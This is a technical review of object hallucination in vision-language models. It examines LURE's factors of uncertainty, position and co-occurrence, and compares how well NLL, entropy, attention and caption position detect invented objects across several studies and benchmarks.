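In 2023, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Yiyang Zhou and colleagues, studied this question in large vision-language models (LVLMs) that write whole paragraphs. The paper links hallucination to three factors and uses them in a correction method called LURE (LVLM Hallucination Revisor). It measures these factors in MiniGPT-4, an open model from the same year.

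**Uncertainty** is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the object word. Zhou and colleagues compared its distribution for hallucinated and real objects in MiniGPT-4's descriptions of 200 COCO images, with hallucinated objects marked by hand. Hallucinated objects mostly scored high, while real objects more often scored low. The score has since become a standard baseline for detection methods, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

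**Position** is the place of the object word divided by the length of the description, so 0.9 means nine-tenths of the way through. In the same 200 descriptions, hallucinated objects clustered towards the end. The pattern also held for 5,000 COCO images, short captions from other models, and images from two other collections. Zhou and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate as the text grows, though later work has complicated the role of position.

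**Co-occurrence** measures how often objects appear together in descriptions. If $S(o)$ is the set of descriptions that mention object $o$, the score of a caption is

$$\text{CoScore} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{|S(o_i) \cap S(o_j)|}{|S(o_i)| + |S(o_j)|}$$

where $i$ runs over the hallucinated objects and $j$ over all the other objects in the caption. If 100 descriptions mention a fork, 300 mention a plate and 80 mention both, the pair contributes 80/400, or 0.2. In MiniGPT-4's descriptions of 5,000 images, captions with hallucinated objects had higher scores than captions without them.

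This comparison is hard to interpret. As written, the formula gives every caption without a hallucinated object a score of 0, so captions with one would almost automatically score higher. Zhou and colleagues may have summed over all objects for the comparison, but that sum grows with the number of objects, and longer captions have more chances to include a hallucinated one.

Zhou and colleagues later measured how many of the suspicious objects were actually hallucinated, this time for six models. The table sets these shares beside each model's overall rate (CHAIRi):

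| Model | All objects | Objects with above-average NLL | Objects late in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 7.3% | 22.1% | 22.7% |
| LLaVA | 11.3% | 10.3% | 33.1% |
| MMGPT | 11.0% | 15.7% | 41.8% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 13.7% | 17.8% | 44.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 16.5% | 22.9% | 25.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.2% | 14.7% | 38.9% |

The overall rates come from a different set of images, so small differences between the columns mean little. In every model, at least three-quarters of the objects with above-average NLL were real. For LLaVA, high NLL does not seem to have raised the risk that an object was invented. Late position was a stronger sign of invented objects than high NLL in all six models, though only slightly for MiniGPT-4, the model used in the original analysis.

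A high NLL can reflect uncertainty about what to mention next rather than about what an object is. One MiniGPT-4 caption described people sitting around a table and then falsely said there was a window in the background. At the step where the model wrote "window", "book" had a probability of 0.17, "window" 0.15, "child" 0.13, "wooden" 0.09 and "small" 0.07. The NLL of "window" was 1.90, and the entropy must have been at least 2.3 nats. A book, a window and a child are different things the model might have mentioned next, and "wooden" and "small" could have described many different objects.

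Greedy decoding would have produced "book" here. Zhou and colleagues tried it on all six models, and it reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object in each one. In five of them, the share fell by 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points, from starting rates between 26.8% and 58.8%. Unlucky sampling therefore explains only a small part of the hallucination in these five models.

### What the theory assumes and proves

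Zhou and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that replaces the vision-language model with a set of linear classifiers, one per object. For object $k$, let $y_k$ be 1 if it is in the image and −1 if it is absent, with equal probability. The classifier receives $d$ normally distributed features with mean $y_k\mu_k$ and variance 1. The larger $\|\mu_k\|$ is, the easier the object is to recognise. Training estimates $\mu_k$ by averaging labelled examples. The argument assumes that $\|\mu_k\|^2$ is much smaller than $d$, and that the number of examples grows in proportion to $d$.

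The theorem on co-occurrence considers two objects that appear together in a fraction $\rho$ of the training examples. When the classifier judges the later object, it adds the score of the earlier one, which represents the influence of the caption so far. According to the theorem, lowering $\rho$ reduces the error on the later object. With $N$ training examples and $a = \|\mu_1\|^2 + \|\mu_2\|^2$, the error derived in the proof simplifies to

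$$\Phi\left(-\frac{a}{\sqrt{a + 2d/(\rho N)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Zhou and colleagues state that this expression increases with $\rho$, but it decreases. With $a = 2$ and $d/N = 1$, the error is 21% when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 26% when $\rho$ is 0.25. As printed, then, the proof contradicts the theorem.

The theorem on uncertainty compares two training sets of the same size. One represents all objects equally, and the other contains only objects whose average predicted probability is low. The theorem states that the average error is no higher with the uncertain objects, on the reasoning that additional examples help most where an object is hard to recognise. (The surrounding text describes this as sampling more certain objects, the opposite of the definition.)

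This result is about choosing training data. It doesn't show that a low-probability word in a finished caption is likely to be false. For position, Zhou and colleagues cite research on how errors accumulate in time series but offer no theorem. The evidence for the three factors therefore comes almost entirely from the measurements.

### Masking and rewriting suspicious objects

LURE replaces an object word with a placeholder if either of these conditions holds:

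$$-\ln p(o_i) \geq \gamma \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{position of } o_i \geq \eta \times \text{length of the caption}$$

A second vision-language model, the revisor, then receives the image and the masked caption. It can restore the word, choose a different one or remove the object from the sentence.

Zhou and colleagues trained the revisor on pairs of flawed and correct descriptions. They took accurate descriptions of 5,000 images and had GPT-3.5 add errors to them. It inserted an object likely to appear in such a scene, along with a noun to which a vision-language model had assigned a high NLL when describing the image. They then masked uncertain objects and those mentioned late in the description, and trained the revisor to produce the original description. Training took about ten minutes on one GPU.

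The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell for all six models, from 26.8% to 19.7% for MiniGPT-4 and from 71.2% to 18.8% for mPLUG-Owl. When MiniGPT-4 itself was trained on the same data, its rate rose to 31.0%.

For MiniGPT-4, Zhou and colleagues also left out one factor at a time. The rate was 21.2% without uncertainty, 22.3% without position and 22.6% without co-occurrence. Leaving out uncertainty reduced the improvement by 1.5 percentage points, the least of the three, and most of the improvement remained.

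LURE removed between 41% and 69% of the hallucinated objects but at most 2.7% of the correct ones. With the strongest epistemic penalty, Xiao and Wang's beam search lost roughly a tenth of the mentions of real objects. The models and captions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap has a plausible explanation. A penalty steers the beam search away from uncertain words, while LURE's revisor can check the image again and restore a correct word, so a noisy score does less damage when it only selects words for that check.

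### Real and invented nouns on AMBER

More recent figures come from Ha, Baek and So (2026), in *First Logit Boosting*, who measured the entropy of nouns in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of the AMBER images:

| Nouns | Number | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 2,949 | 1.948 |
| Hallucinated objects | 589 | 3.265 |
| All nouns | 16,397 | 2.305 |
| Nouns after "the" | 4,858 | 2.001 |
| Nouns after "a" | 2,286 | 3.190 |

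Hallucinated objects had a mean entropy 1.32 higher than real ones. The decoding method probably contributed to this gap. Ha and colleagues sampled the captions, and sampling is most likely to pick an improbable word where the entropy is high. With greedy decoding, the share of hallucinated objects in the same model's captions fell from 11.5% to 7.1%. Some of the invented nouns in the table may therefore be improbable words that sampling happened to pick at high-entropy steps, rather than the words with the highest probability.

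Ha and colleagues measured entropy to explain a side effect of their method, First Logit Boosting. The method saves the logits from the first position of the caption, where the image's influence should be strongest, and adds a fraction of them at every later step to maintain that influence. But the most likely first token is "The", so the method also makes later sentences more likely to begin with "The".

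This side effect mattered more than the intended one. Boosting only the nouns lowered the share of hallucinated objects from 11.9% to 9.2%, while boosting only "The" lowered it to 6.5%. The complete method lowered it to 5.7%. Captions with the boosted "The" still covered about half of the objects in the images.

### What the article effect means for entropy

Nouns after "a" had a mean entropy 1.19 higher than nouns after "the", a gap almost as large as the one between hallucinated and real objects. Among the nouns that Ha and colleagues could label as real or hallucinated, 23% of those after "a" were hallucinated, compared with 6% of those after "the".

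Ha and colleagues suggest that "The" leads the model back to objects it has already described, and they see the lower entropy as the main reason hallucinations drop. Yet boosting "The" alone cut the share of hallucinated objects almost in half while reducing the mean entropy of nouns only from 2.305 to 2.210. A simpler explanation is that the article changes which nouns are likely to follow. "The" usually refers to something the caption has already mentioned, which leaves few candidates, while "A" usually introduces something new. After "There is a", even a model that identifies every object in a crowded kitchen could continue with dozens of correct words.

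High entropy after "a" may therefore reflect how many things the caption could mention next, rather than doubt about whether they are there. Low entropy after "the" may only mean that the caption has already mentioned the noun. Some nouns after "the" don't name objects in the scene at all. For example, many of the captions that Ha and colleagues print begin with "The image", where "image" is nearly certain whatever the picture shows.

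By a rough calculation, the article before an object could account for about a third of the observed entropy gap, even without any uncertainty about the image. The calculation assumes that entropy depends only on the article, at 2.00 after "the" and 3.19 after "a". Among real objects, 2,424 came after "the" and 853 after "a". Among hallucinated objects, 150 came after "the" and 248 after "a". Mean entropy would then be 2.31 for real objects and 2.74 for hallucinated ones, a difference of 0.43. The counts and the entropies come from separate tallies, so the true share could be quite different.

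Scoring only the first mention of each object removes many of the easily predicted nouns that follow "the". A stricter test would compare real and hallucinated objects that follow the same article. If the gap between them remained, it would be better evidence that entropy carries information about the image.

### Why weak visual evidence should spread probability

There is good reason to expect token probability and entropy to carry some information about whether an object is invented. No clear view supports an invented object, so other words should keep more of the probability. Suppose the caption so far makes "fork", "knife", "spoon" and "napkin" equally likely, each with a logit of 0. Without visual evidence, each word has a probability of 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39 nats. If a clear view of a fork adds 4 to its logit, the probability of "fork" rises to 0.95 and the entropy falls to 0.26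 nats. If a blurred view adds only 1, the probability is 0.48 and the entropy is 1.27 nats.

The effect depends on the text leaving the choice open, so a strong language prior can hide it.

Experiments that change the image support this account. *Vision Is Not Overhead* (2026) compares a model's predictions for the same text when given the correct image and when given a mismatched one. On questions about scanned documents, the correct image lowered mean entropy from 0.72 to 0.26 nats. Chen and colleagues replaced photographs with a blank grey image but kept the original captions and labels. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, NLL and entropy then separated hallucinated objects from real ones no better than guessing. Both scores depend on the image, so grammar can't explain everything they detect.

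However, removing the image doesn't always raise the entropy. *NoLan* (2026) reports LLaVA-1.5's entropy with and without the image on four benchmarks. Removing the image raised the entropy on three of them, for example from 2.99 to 3.71 on MME, a set of questions about images. On LLaVA-Bench, which asks for longer answers, removing it lowered the entropy from 4.19 to 3.55. An image can also add things to describe, which widens the choice of words.

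When a model writes a hallucinated object, its other candidate words sometimes include objects that are in the image. In *Revisit What You See*, Cho and Kim (2025) examined 190 steps at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a hallucinated object under greedy decoding. The 50 most likely alternatives included the name of a real object at 63.2% of these steps, and the top 500 did at 95.8%. In an example from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model wrote "person" while "mountain", "landscape" and "painting" were among its top five candidates. However, a real object in the top 50 is weak evidence that the model was uncertain, because a token can rank that high with almost no probability, and the top 50 may well include a real object at other steps too.

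### Why a difference in averages isn't yet a detector

A detector has to judge one object at a time, so it matters how widely the scores vary around their averages. Suppose the entropies of real and hallucinated objects on AMBER followed normal distributions with the measured means, 1.948 and 3.265, and the same standard deviation. (Real entropies can't be negative, so this is only an approximation.) A program flags every object with an entropy above 2.61, halfway between the means:

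| Standard deviation | AUROC | Hallucinated objects flagged (of 589) | Real objects flagged (of 2,949) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 534 | 277 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 82% | 439 | 752 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 394 | 974 | 29% |
| 2.0 | 68% | 370 | 1,094 | 25% |

The difference in means is the same in every row, but the detector's performance ranges from good to poor. Even in the top row, a third of the flags are wrong, because there are five times as many real objects as hallucinated ones. Chen and colleagues tested six models on COCO images and found an average AUROC of 70.3% for NLL and 71.9% for entropy, which is closest to the lower half of the table.

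## How well do the scores separate real from invented objects?

NLL and entropy separate real from invented objects better than chance, but they make many mistakes. Chen and colleagues made the broadest measurement, which covers six models under the same conditions. Their figures are also less open to bias than most because they set out to examine existing detectors, whereas most other recent figures come from papers that propose a new detector and use NLL and entropy as the baselines to beat.

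### Six open models on the same images

Chen and colleagues drew 5,000 random images from COCO's 2014 validation set and gave every model the prompt "Describe this image in detail". For each object, they took the score of the first token of its first mention and compared it with the object's CHAIR label. Hallucinated objects are the target class for AUPRC, so random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the hallucination rate.

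| Model | Hallucination rate | AUROC, NLL | AUROC, entropy | AUPRC, NLL | AUPRC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% | 81.1% | 82.5% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 47.2% | 46.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% | 66.5% | 68.5% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 15.1% | 65.4% | 67.3% | 27.0% | 29.7% |
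| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% | 64.3% | 65.8% | 30.4% | 31.2% |
| Average | 21.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 41.0% | 42.2% |

InstructBLIP pulls the averages up. Without it, they would be 68.2% for NLL and 69.7% for entropy.

Entropy has a higher AUROC than NLL for every model, but only by 1 to 2 percentage points. Users therefore lose little by using NLL if their interface returns only the log probability of each generated token.

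The AUPRC values vary much more (with entropy, from 62.1% for InstructBLIP to 29.7% for Gemma), but most of this variation comes from differences in hallucination rates. Entropy's AUPRC is 2.4 times that of guessing for InstructBLIP, 2.0 times for Gemma, and between 1.7 and 2.0 times for the other four models.

Both scores work better on the three older models, InstructBLIP and the two versions of LLaVA-1.5, all from 2023. Entropy's AUROC averages 76.5% on these models and 67.2% on the other three. The older models are also all built on the language model Vicuna, and the newer ones are not, so age may not be the reason.

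Label errors may also explain part of the difference. Suppose a fraction $m$ of the objects labelled hallucinated are in fact real, and have scores like those of other real objects. If $A$ is the AUROC with correct labels, the measured value is roughly

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1 - m)\,A + m \times 50\%$$

If a fifth of the labels were wrong, Qwen3-VL's measured AUROC of 68.5% would correspond to a true AUROC of about 73%. The actual share of wrong labels is unknown because these results already exclude the word "orange".

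### The distance to internal-signal scores

Of the five internal-signal scores that Chen and colleagues tested, the Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR) had the best averages. It adds up the attention from the object's token to the image over a chosen range of layers. Its AUROC averaged 81.3% and its AUPRC 50.4%, which are 9.4 and 8.2 points higher than entropy's. Part of that lead may have little to do with the image, since a rule that uses only the word's position in the caption averages 79.7% AUROC.

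Scores based on internal signals don't always do better than entropy or NLL. For Qwen3-VL, entropy had a higher AUPRC (38.9%) than three of the five internal-signal scores. One of the three was GLSim (30.4%), which compares the hidden state of the object's token with those of image patches and the prompt. For Gemma, GLSim was the best of all the scores, but another method based on similar comparisons had an AUROC of only 53.9%, well below NLL.

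NLL and entropy also need no tuning, while four of the internal-signal scores require the user to choose layers or other settings. For models that the original papers had not covered, Chen and colleagues searched for the best settings on 500 labelled training images. Without labelled data, someone using a new model would have to guess them.

Output-only scores such as NLL and entropy save little time compared with SVAR, which is the better score. Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026) timed several detectors in *Instruction Lens Score*. LLaVA-1.5 needed 1,870 milliseconds to write an answer, and computing SVAR added 12.9 milliseconds, or about 0.7%. The practical advantage of NLL and entropy is that they don't require access to the model's attention weights, as SVAR does.

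### Updated models, other prompts and other images

Chen and colleagues also tested later versions of two of the models. The AUROC for Qwen3.5-9B was 68.2% with NLL and 70.8% with entropy. For InternVL3.5-8B, it was 66.9% with NLL and 69.0% with entropy. Each value is 1.7 to 3.2 points higher than for the earlier version of the same model, so there is no sign here that the scores become less useful as these models are updated.

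The wording of the prompt made little difference on average. When the prompt asked for the most obvious objects first and then background details, the average AUROC rose by about half a point, to 70.8% for NLL and 72.3% for entropy. The largest change was a rise of 2.5 points for entropy with LLaVA-1.5-13B. The published results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are identical under both prompts in every column, which is very unlikely if the captions changed at all, so that row may have been copied from the results for the original prompt. Sampling the captions at temperature 1, with three random seeds, did not change the overall pattern either.

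A different image collection had a much larger effect. The table shows the results for 5,000 images from Objects365, which has 365 object categories instead of COCO's 80:

| Model | Hallucination rate | AUROC, NLL | AUROC, entropy | AUPRC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 34.4% | 73.1% | 73.8% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.2% | 69.8% | 69.9% | 57.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.8% | 69.0% | 69.4% | 55.5% |
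| InternVL2-8B | 37.1% | 57.7% | 58.4% | 46.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 41.3% | 57.8% | 58.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.7% | 56.0% | 56.7% | 50.8% |
| Average | 38.8% | 63.9% | 64.4% | 53.1% |

For the three newer models, the scores are only 6 to 8 points better than guessing. The average AUPRC for entropy is still higher than on COCO (53.1% compared with 42.2%) because the hallucination rate is higher. However, it is 1.4 times the AUPRC of guessing, down from 2.0 times on COCO.

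Internal-signal scores also perform worse on Objects365 than on COCO. GLSim has the highest average AUROC on Objects365, at 71.4%. It leads entropy by 7.0 points, a smaller lead than SVAR's on COCO.

Some of the drop may again come from the labels. Objects365 has only outlined objects, without the human-written captions that fill gaps in COCO's annotations. If annotators missed a plainly visible lamp and a model confidently mentions it, the mention gets a low suspicion score but is labelled as hallucinated. Such errors would pull the AUROC towards 50%, although nobody has measured how often they happen in these data.

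### Baselines in papers that propose detectors

Lai and colleagues tested five models on COCO and Objects365, using 5,000 images per experiment and averaging over three random seeds. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on COCO captions. The table sets their AUROC values on COCO beside those of Chen and colleagues, with NLL first and entropy second:

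| Model | Chen and colleagues | Lai and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.4% / 73.4% | 65.2% / 63.3% | 71.5% / 72.6% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 81.1% / 82.5% | 78.4% / 67.8% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.5% / 68.5% | 64.1% / 66.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | – | 63.6% / 65.4% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | – | – | 61.8% / 62.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | – | 64.3% / 65.6% | – |
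| mPLUG-Owl3-8B | – | 66.1% / 57.3% | – |

Most values lie between 60% and 75%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wen and colleagues report values within a percentage point of those from Chen and colleagues, while Lai and colleagues report values 7 to 10 points lower.

Song and colleagues tested entropy and three other output-only scores (maximum probability, the top-two margin and energy) on 1,000 COCO images, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B, and plotted the results as curves. The strongest baseline was the attention score SVAR, with an AUROC of 74.9% for the 7B model and 74.7% for the 13B model, so all four output-only scores were below that. Their own method, which measures how widely attention is spread over image regions, reached 76.6% and 75.7%. None of the alternatives to NLL and entropy therefore offers a large improvement, at least for LLaVA-1.5.

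NLL did much worse on Hall-COCO, a set of images chosen to induce hallucinations. Used as LURE's uncertainty score, it classified objects there with an accuracy of only 50.57%, close to chance. A badly placed cut-off can produce such a figure even if the scores partly separate real from invented objects. The choice of images probably matters too, because images that reliably induce hallucinations may produce few of the low-confidence errors that NLL catches most easily.

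### Why the same score gets different figures

The most confusing difference between the papers is the choice of target class. With NLL on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and colleagues report an AUPRC of 47.2% and Lai and colleagues report 84.2%, but the higher figure is the weaker result. Lai and colleagues score how likely an object is to be real, and their values are consistent with real objects being the target class. They give a hallucination rate of 22.3% for this model, so guessing would score 77.7%. For Qwen3-VL, their AUPRC of 91.5% is only about 2 points above guessing.

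AUPRC depends on which class is the target. In the earlier example, the two hallucinated objects had NLLs of 2.0 and 0.6, and the four real ones had 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With hallucinated objects as the target, the AUPRC was 83%. With real objects as the target, the objects are ranked from the lowest NLL, so the first three are real, the fourth is hallucinated and the fifth is real. The precisions at the real objects are 100%, 100%, 100% and 80%, which gives an AUPRC of 95%. The AUROC is 87.5% in both cases, so it is the safer measure for comparing papers.

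The papers also count objects differently. Lai and colleagues compute the hallucination rate over all object tokens in the captions, while Chen and colleagues count each object once. Counting every mention lowers the rate, as it does with CHAIRi. For Qwen3-VL on COCO, Lai and colleagues report a rate of 10.7% and Chen and colleagues report 20.8%, even though their prompts were nearly the same.

The limit on caption length matters for some models. Wen and colleagues stopped captions after 128 tokens, while Chen and colleagues allowed 512, as did Lai and colleagues. The difference should hardly matter for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Song and colleagues found that 46.9% of its captions contained a hallucinated object with a limit of 128 tokens and 47.9% with 256, though only 21.3% did with 64. But Qwen3-VL's captions averaged about 400 tokens in Wang and Lai's tests, so a limit of 128 would remove most of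 the text.

The way a study scores object names that span several tokens probably makes little difference to its results. Wen and colleagues tested their own detector with the first token, the last token and the average of all tokens. The first token gave the best AUROC on all three models, but the largest difference was 1.6 points. They didn't repeat the comparison for NLL or entropy, which could be more sensitive to this choice.

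Chance explains some of the smaller gaps. Wen and colleagues set aside 20% of their 5,000 images for testing and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. For Qwen2.5-VL, entropy's AUROC had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the seeds, larger than its 1.8-point advantage over NLL. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the standard deviation was only 0.4 points.

None of this explains the largest discrepancies. Lai and colleagues found that entropy did 10.6 points worse than NLL for InstructBLIP and 8.8 points worse for mPLUG-Owl3, while the largest gap Chen and colleagues found was 2.6 points, for Qwen3.5-9B. The two scores are closely related under greedy decoding, so a gap of 10 points suggests a difference in decoding or in the code.

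Papers report very different results for GLSim. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 83.5% and Lai and colleagues report 83.2%, but Wen and colleagues report only 52.9%. Wen and colleagues list the same main settings as Chen and colleagues, including the layers and the number of image patches.

Researchers who propose a detector have more reason to check and tune their own method than its competitors. They can neglect a baseline without acting in bad faith, because people seldom look for errors when a baseline performs poorly. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Lai and colleagues report that their method beat entropy by 23.6 points. In Chen and colleagues' test of the same model, the best internal-signal score beat entropy by 10.6 points. At least part of the larger lead comes from a lower score for entropy, though the new method may also be better than the older ones.

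Wen and colleagues' detector also has an advantage over NLL and entropy because it is a small neural network trained on labelled objects from 70% of the images. Its AUROC was 87.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 82.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 87.1% for InternVL2.5. Training it requires thousands of annotated images, so it suits different practical needs from an untrained score.

These differences barely show in Wen and colleagues' accuracy figures because most objects are real. For Qwen2.5-VL, all seven detectors had an accuracy between 86.6% and 87.6%, although their AUROCs ranged from 63.6% to 82.6%.

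### Captions compared with yes/no questions

The same two scores often do much better when the model answers a direct question about an object. POPE is a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?", some about objects that are present and some about absent ones. Wen and colleagues used it alongside similar questions about images from Pascal VOC, a collection with 20 object categories. These are the AUROC values for entropy:

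| Model | COCO captions | POPE | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.6% | 81.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.4% | 80.8% | 90.9% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 62.4% | 83.2% | 89.9% |

On POPE, entropy scored 83.2% for InternVL2.5, higher than the 81.1% for Wen and colleagues' detector. On AMBER's yes/no questions about objects, entropy scored 86.9% for Qwen2.5-VL, almost the same as their detector's 87.1%.

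A likely reason is that a model answering a yes/no question has little to be uncertain about except the object, whereas in a caption the choice of topic, name and wording also adds to the entropy. If so, part of the scores' weakness on captions comes from the task rather than from a lack of visual information in the probabilities.

But the size of the advantage is uncertain. Lai and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE and report an AUROC of 52.6% for entropy, 28.5 points below Wen and colleagues' figure. For Qwen3-VL they report 73.5%, higher than their figure for captions.

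### How many flags would be right?

An AUROC doesn't tell a user how often a flag is correct. That depends on the cut-off and on the hallucination rate. Let $h$ be the hallucination rate, $T$ the share of invented objects that the program flags, and $F$ the share of real objects that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{hT}{hT + (1-h)F}$$

A cut-off that catches 60% of invented objects and flags 25% of real ones would correspond to an AUROC of about 74% if both groups had normally distributed scores with equal spread. That is slightly better than the average for entropy on COCO.

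The detector flags 60% of invented objects and about 25% of real ones, but the share of its flags that are correct depends on the hallucination rate. At a rate of 15%, about that of Gemma, 1,000 objects include 150 invented and 850 real ones. The detector flags 90 of the invented objects and about 212 of the real ones, so about 30% of its flags are correct. At a rate of 26%, about that of InstructBLIP, it flags 156 of 260 invented objects and 185 of 740 real ones, so about 46% are correct.

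Moving the cut-off exchanges one kind of error for the other. Under the same assumption of normal scores, the options look roughly like this:

| Invented objects flagged | Real objects flagged | Precision at a 15% rate | Precision at a 26% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 5% | 46% | 63% |
| 60% | 25% | 30% | 46% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% | 33% |

A strict cut-off makes the flags more reliable but misses three-quarters of the invented objects. Loosening it catches nearly all of them but also flags most of the caption.

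The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens to flagged objects. Deleting every object flagged at the middle cut-off would lower the hallucination rate from 15% to about 9%, but it would also remove a quarter of the correct objects. If flagged words only go to a second check, as in LURE, false alarms do much less damage.

Choosing the cut-off also requires labelled captions. A cut-off chosen for one model may not suit another, since Xiao and Wang found that the same entropy corresponded to different risks of hallucination in different models.

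### Larger and closed models

The largest model in any of these 2026 comparisons has 13 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues attribute this limit to their computing resources and warn that the most capable models available may hallucinate at different rates.

The only direct evidence on model size within one family comes from LLaVA-1.5. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed the AUROC by 0.2 points for both NLL and entropy, in opposite directions. Size made almost no difference in this comparison, but it covers only one pair of similar models from 2023 and can't show what happens in a model many times larger.

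None of the four studies includes a closed commercial model. Chen and colleagues tested the workaround of having a second model score the captions, but only with open models and two internal-signal scores. How well each score worked seemed to depend more on the scoring model than on the captioning model. It is still unclear whether NLL and entropy would carry over from one model to another.

Better models may also make the task harder. Lai and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA-1.5 with additional training on AI feedback, which had a hallucination rate of 6.7%. GLSim's AUROC was 72.4% for this version, compared with 83.2% for the original. Lai and colleagues suggest that the extra training had removed the easy cases and left the difficult ones. They didn't report NLL or entropy for this version. Even if those scores separated real from invented objects as well as before, a cut-off that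 flags 60% of invented objects and 25% of real ones would have a precision of only about 15% at a 6.7% hallucination rate.

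## Why do invented objects appear late in captions, and how does position distort the evidence?

Invented objects tend to appear late in a caption. On COCO, a program that ignores the image and the probabilities and rates later objects as more likely to be invented detects them better than NLL or entropy does. This complicates the evidence about every other score, because attention to the image and the predictability of the next word also change over the course of a caption. They can differ between real and invented objects merely because invented objects tend to come later.

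### How late they appear

Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that hallucinated objects clustered towards the end of MiniGPT-4's descriptions. Zohrabi and colleagues saw the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO images. The model's captions average about 90 tokens. Hallucinated objects were uncommon between tokens 10 and 30, and real objects were uncommon between tokens 110 and 130.

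Chen and colleagues plotted the positions of objects in captions from their six models and found that all six were more likely to hallucinate objects mentioned later. The pattern was clearest in InstructBLIP and the two versions of LLaVA-1.5.

They then used position as a detector, giving each object a suspicion score equal to the position of its first token in the caption. The AUROC of this score is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated object comes later than a randomly chosen real one. A second version divided the position by the caption's length.

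| Model | AUROC, position | AUROC, position ÷ length | AUROC, entropy | AUPRC, position | AUPRC, position ÷ length | AUPRC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5% | 88.7% | 82.5% | 66.3% | 67.9% | 62.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4% | 84.7% | 73.4% | 54.7% | 59.8% | 46.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2% | 84.6% | 73.6% | 50.9% | 56.3% | 45.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0% | 77.8% | 65.8% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 31.2% |
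| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 68.5% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 72.2% | 72.7% | 67.3% | 27.2% | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| Average | 79.7% | 80.5% | 71.9% | 45.5% | 49.0% | 42.2% |

Position has a higher AUROC than entropy for every model, by 5 to 11 percentage points. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, it also scores higher than NLL, which reaches 72.2%. Among updated models, position scores 78.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and 76.3% for InternVL3.5-8B, compared with 70.8% and 69.0% for entropy. The AUPRC values are closer. On that measure, entropy does slightly better than position alone for Qwen3-VL and Gemma, and about as well as position divided by caption length, which is known only once the caption is finished.

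Position's advantage over entropy nearly disappears on Objects365, where its average AUROC is 66.0%, compared with 64.4% for entropy. The two signals perform equally well for Qwen3-VL, at about 57%, and entropy does better for Gemma, at 58.1% compared with 56.2%. Missing annotations may be part of the reason, because a real object that no annotator outlined can be labeled as hallucinated wherever it appears in a caption.

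Position is also poor at identifying the few objects most likely to be hallucinated. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested relative position and entropy on three models from 2023. They reported the AUROC and the share of hallucinated objects that each score flags when the cut-off flags only 5% of real objects, compared with the 5% that guessing would flag.

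| Model | AUROC, position | AUROC, entropy | Caught at 5% false alarms, position | Caught at 5% false alarms, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.7% | 67.7% | 4.3% | 16.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 70.5% | 65.5% | 12.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 71.1% | 70.7% | 4.8% | 23.3% |

For two of the models, flagging only the last objects worked no better than guessing. Many captions end with a summary that mentions real objects again. For example, *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes a LLaVA-1.5 caption of a beach in which the last sentence mentions the people from the opening again. If Zheng and colleagues scored repeated mentions, such endings would put real objects in the last positions. This might also explain why they report an AUROC of 70.7% for relative position on LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Chen and colleagues, who score only first mentions, report 84.7%.

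### Three explanations for late errors

In the oldest explanation, Zhou and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate as the text grows. Chen and colleagues describe a related possibility, that the language prior strengthens because the model begins to predict objects from those it has already named.

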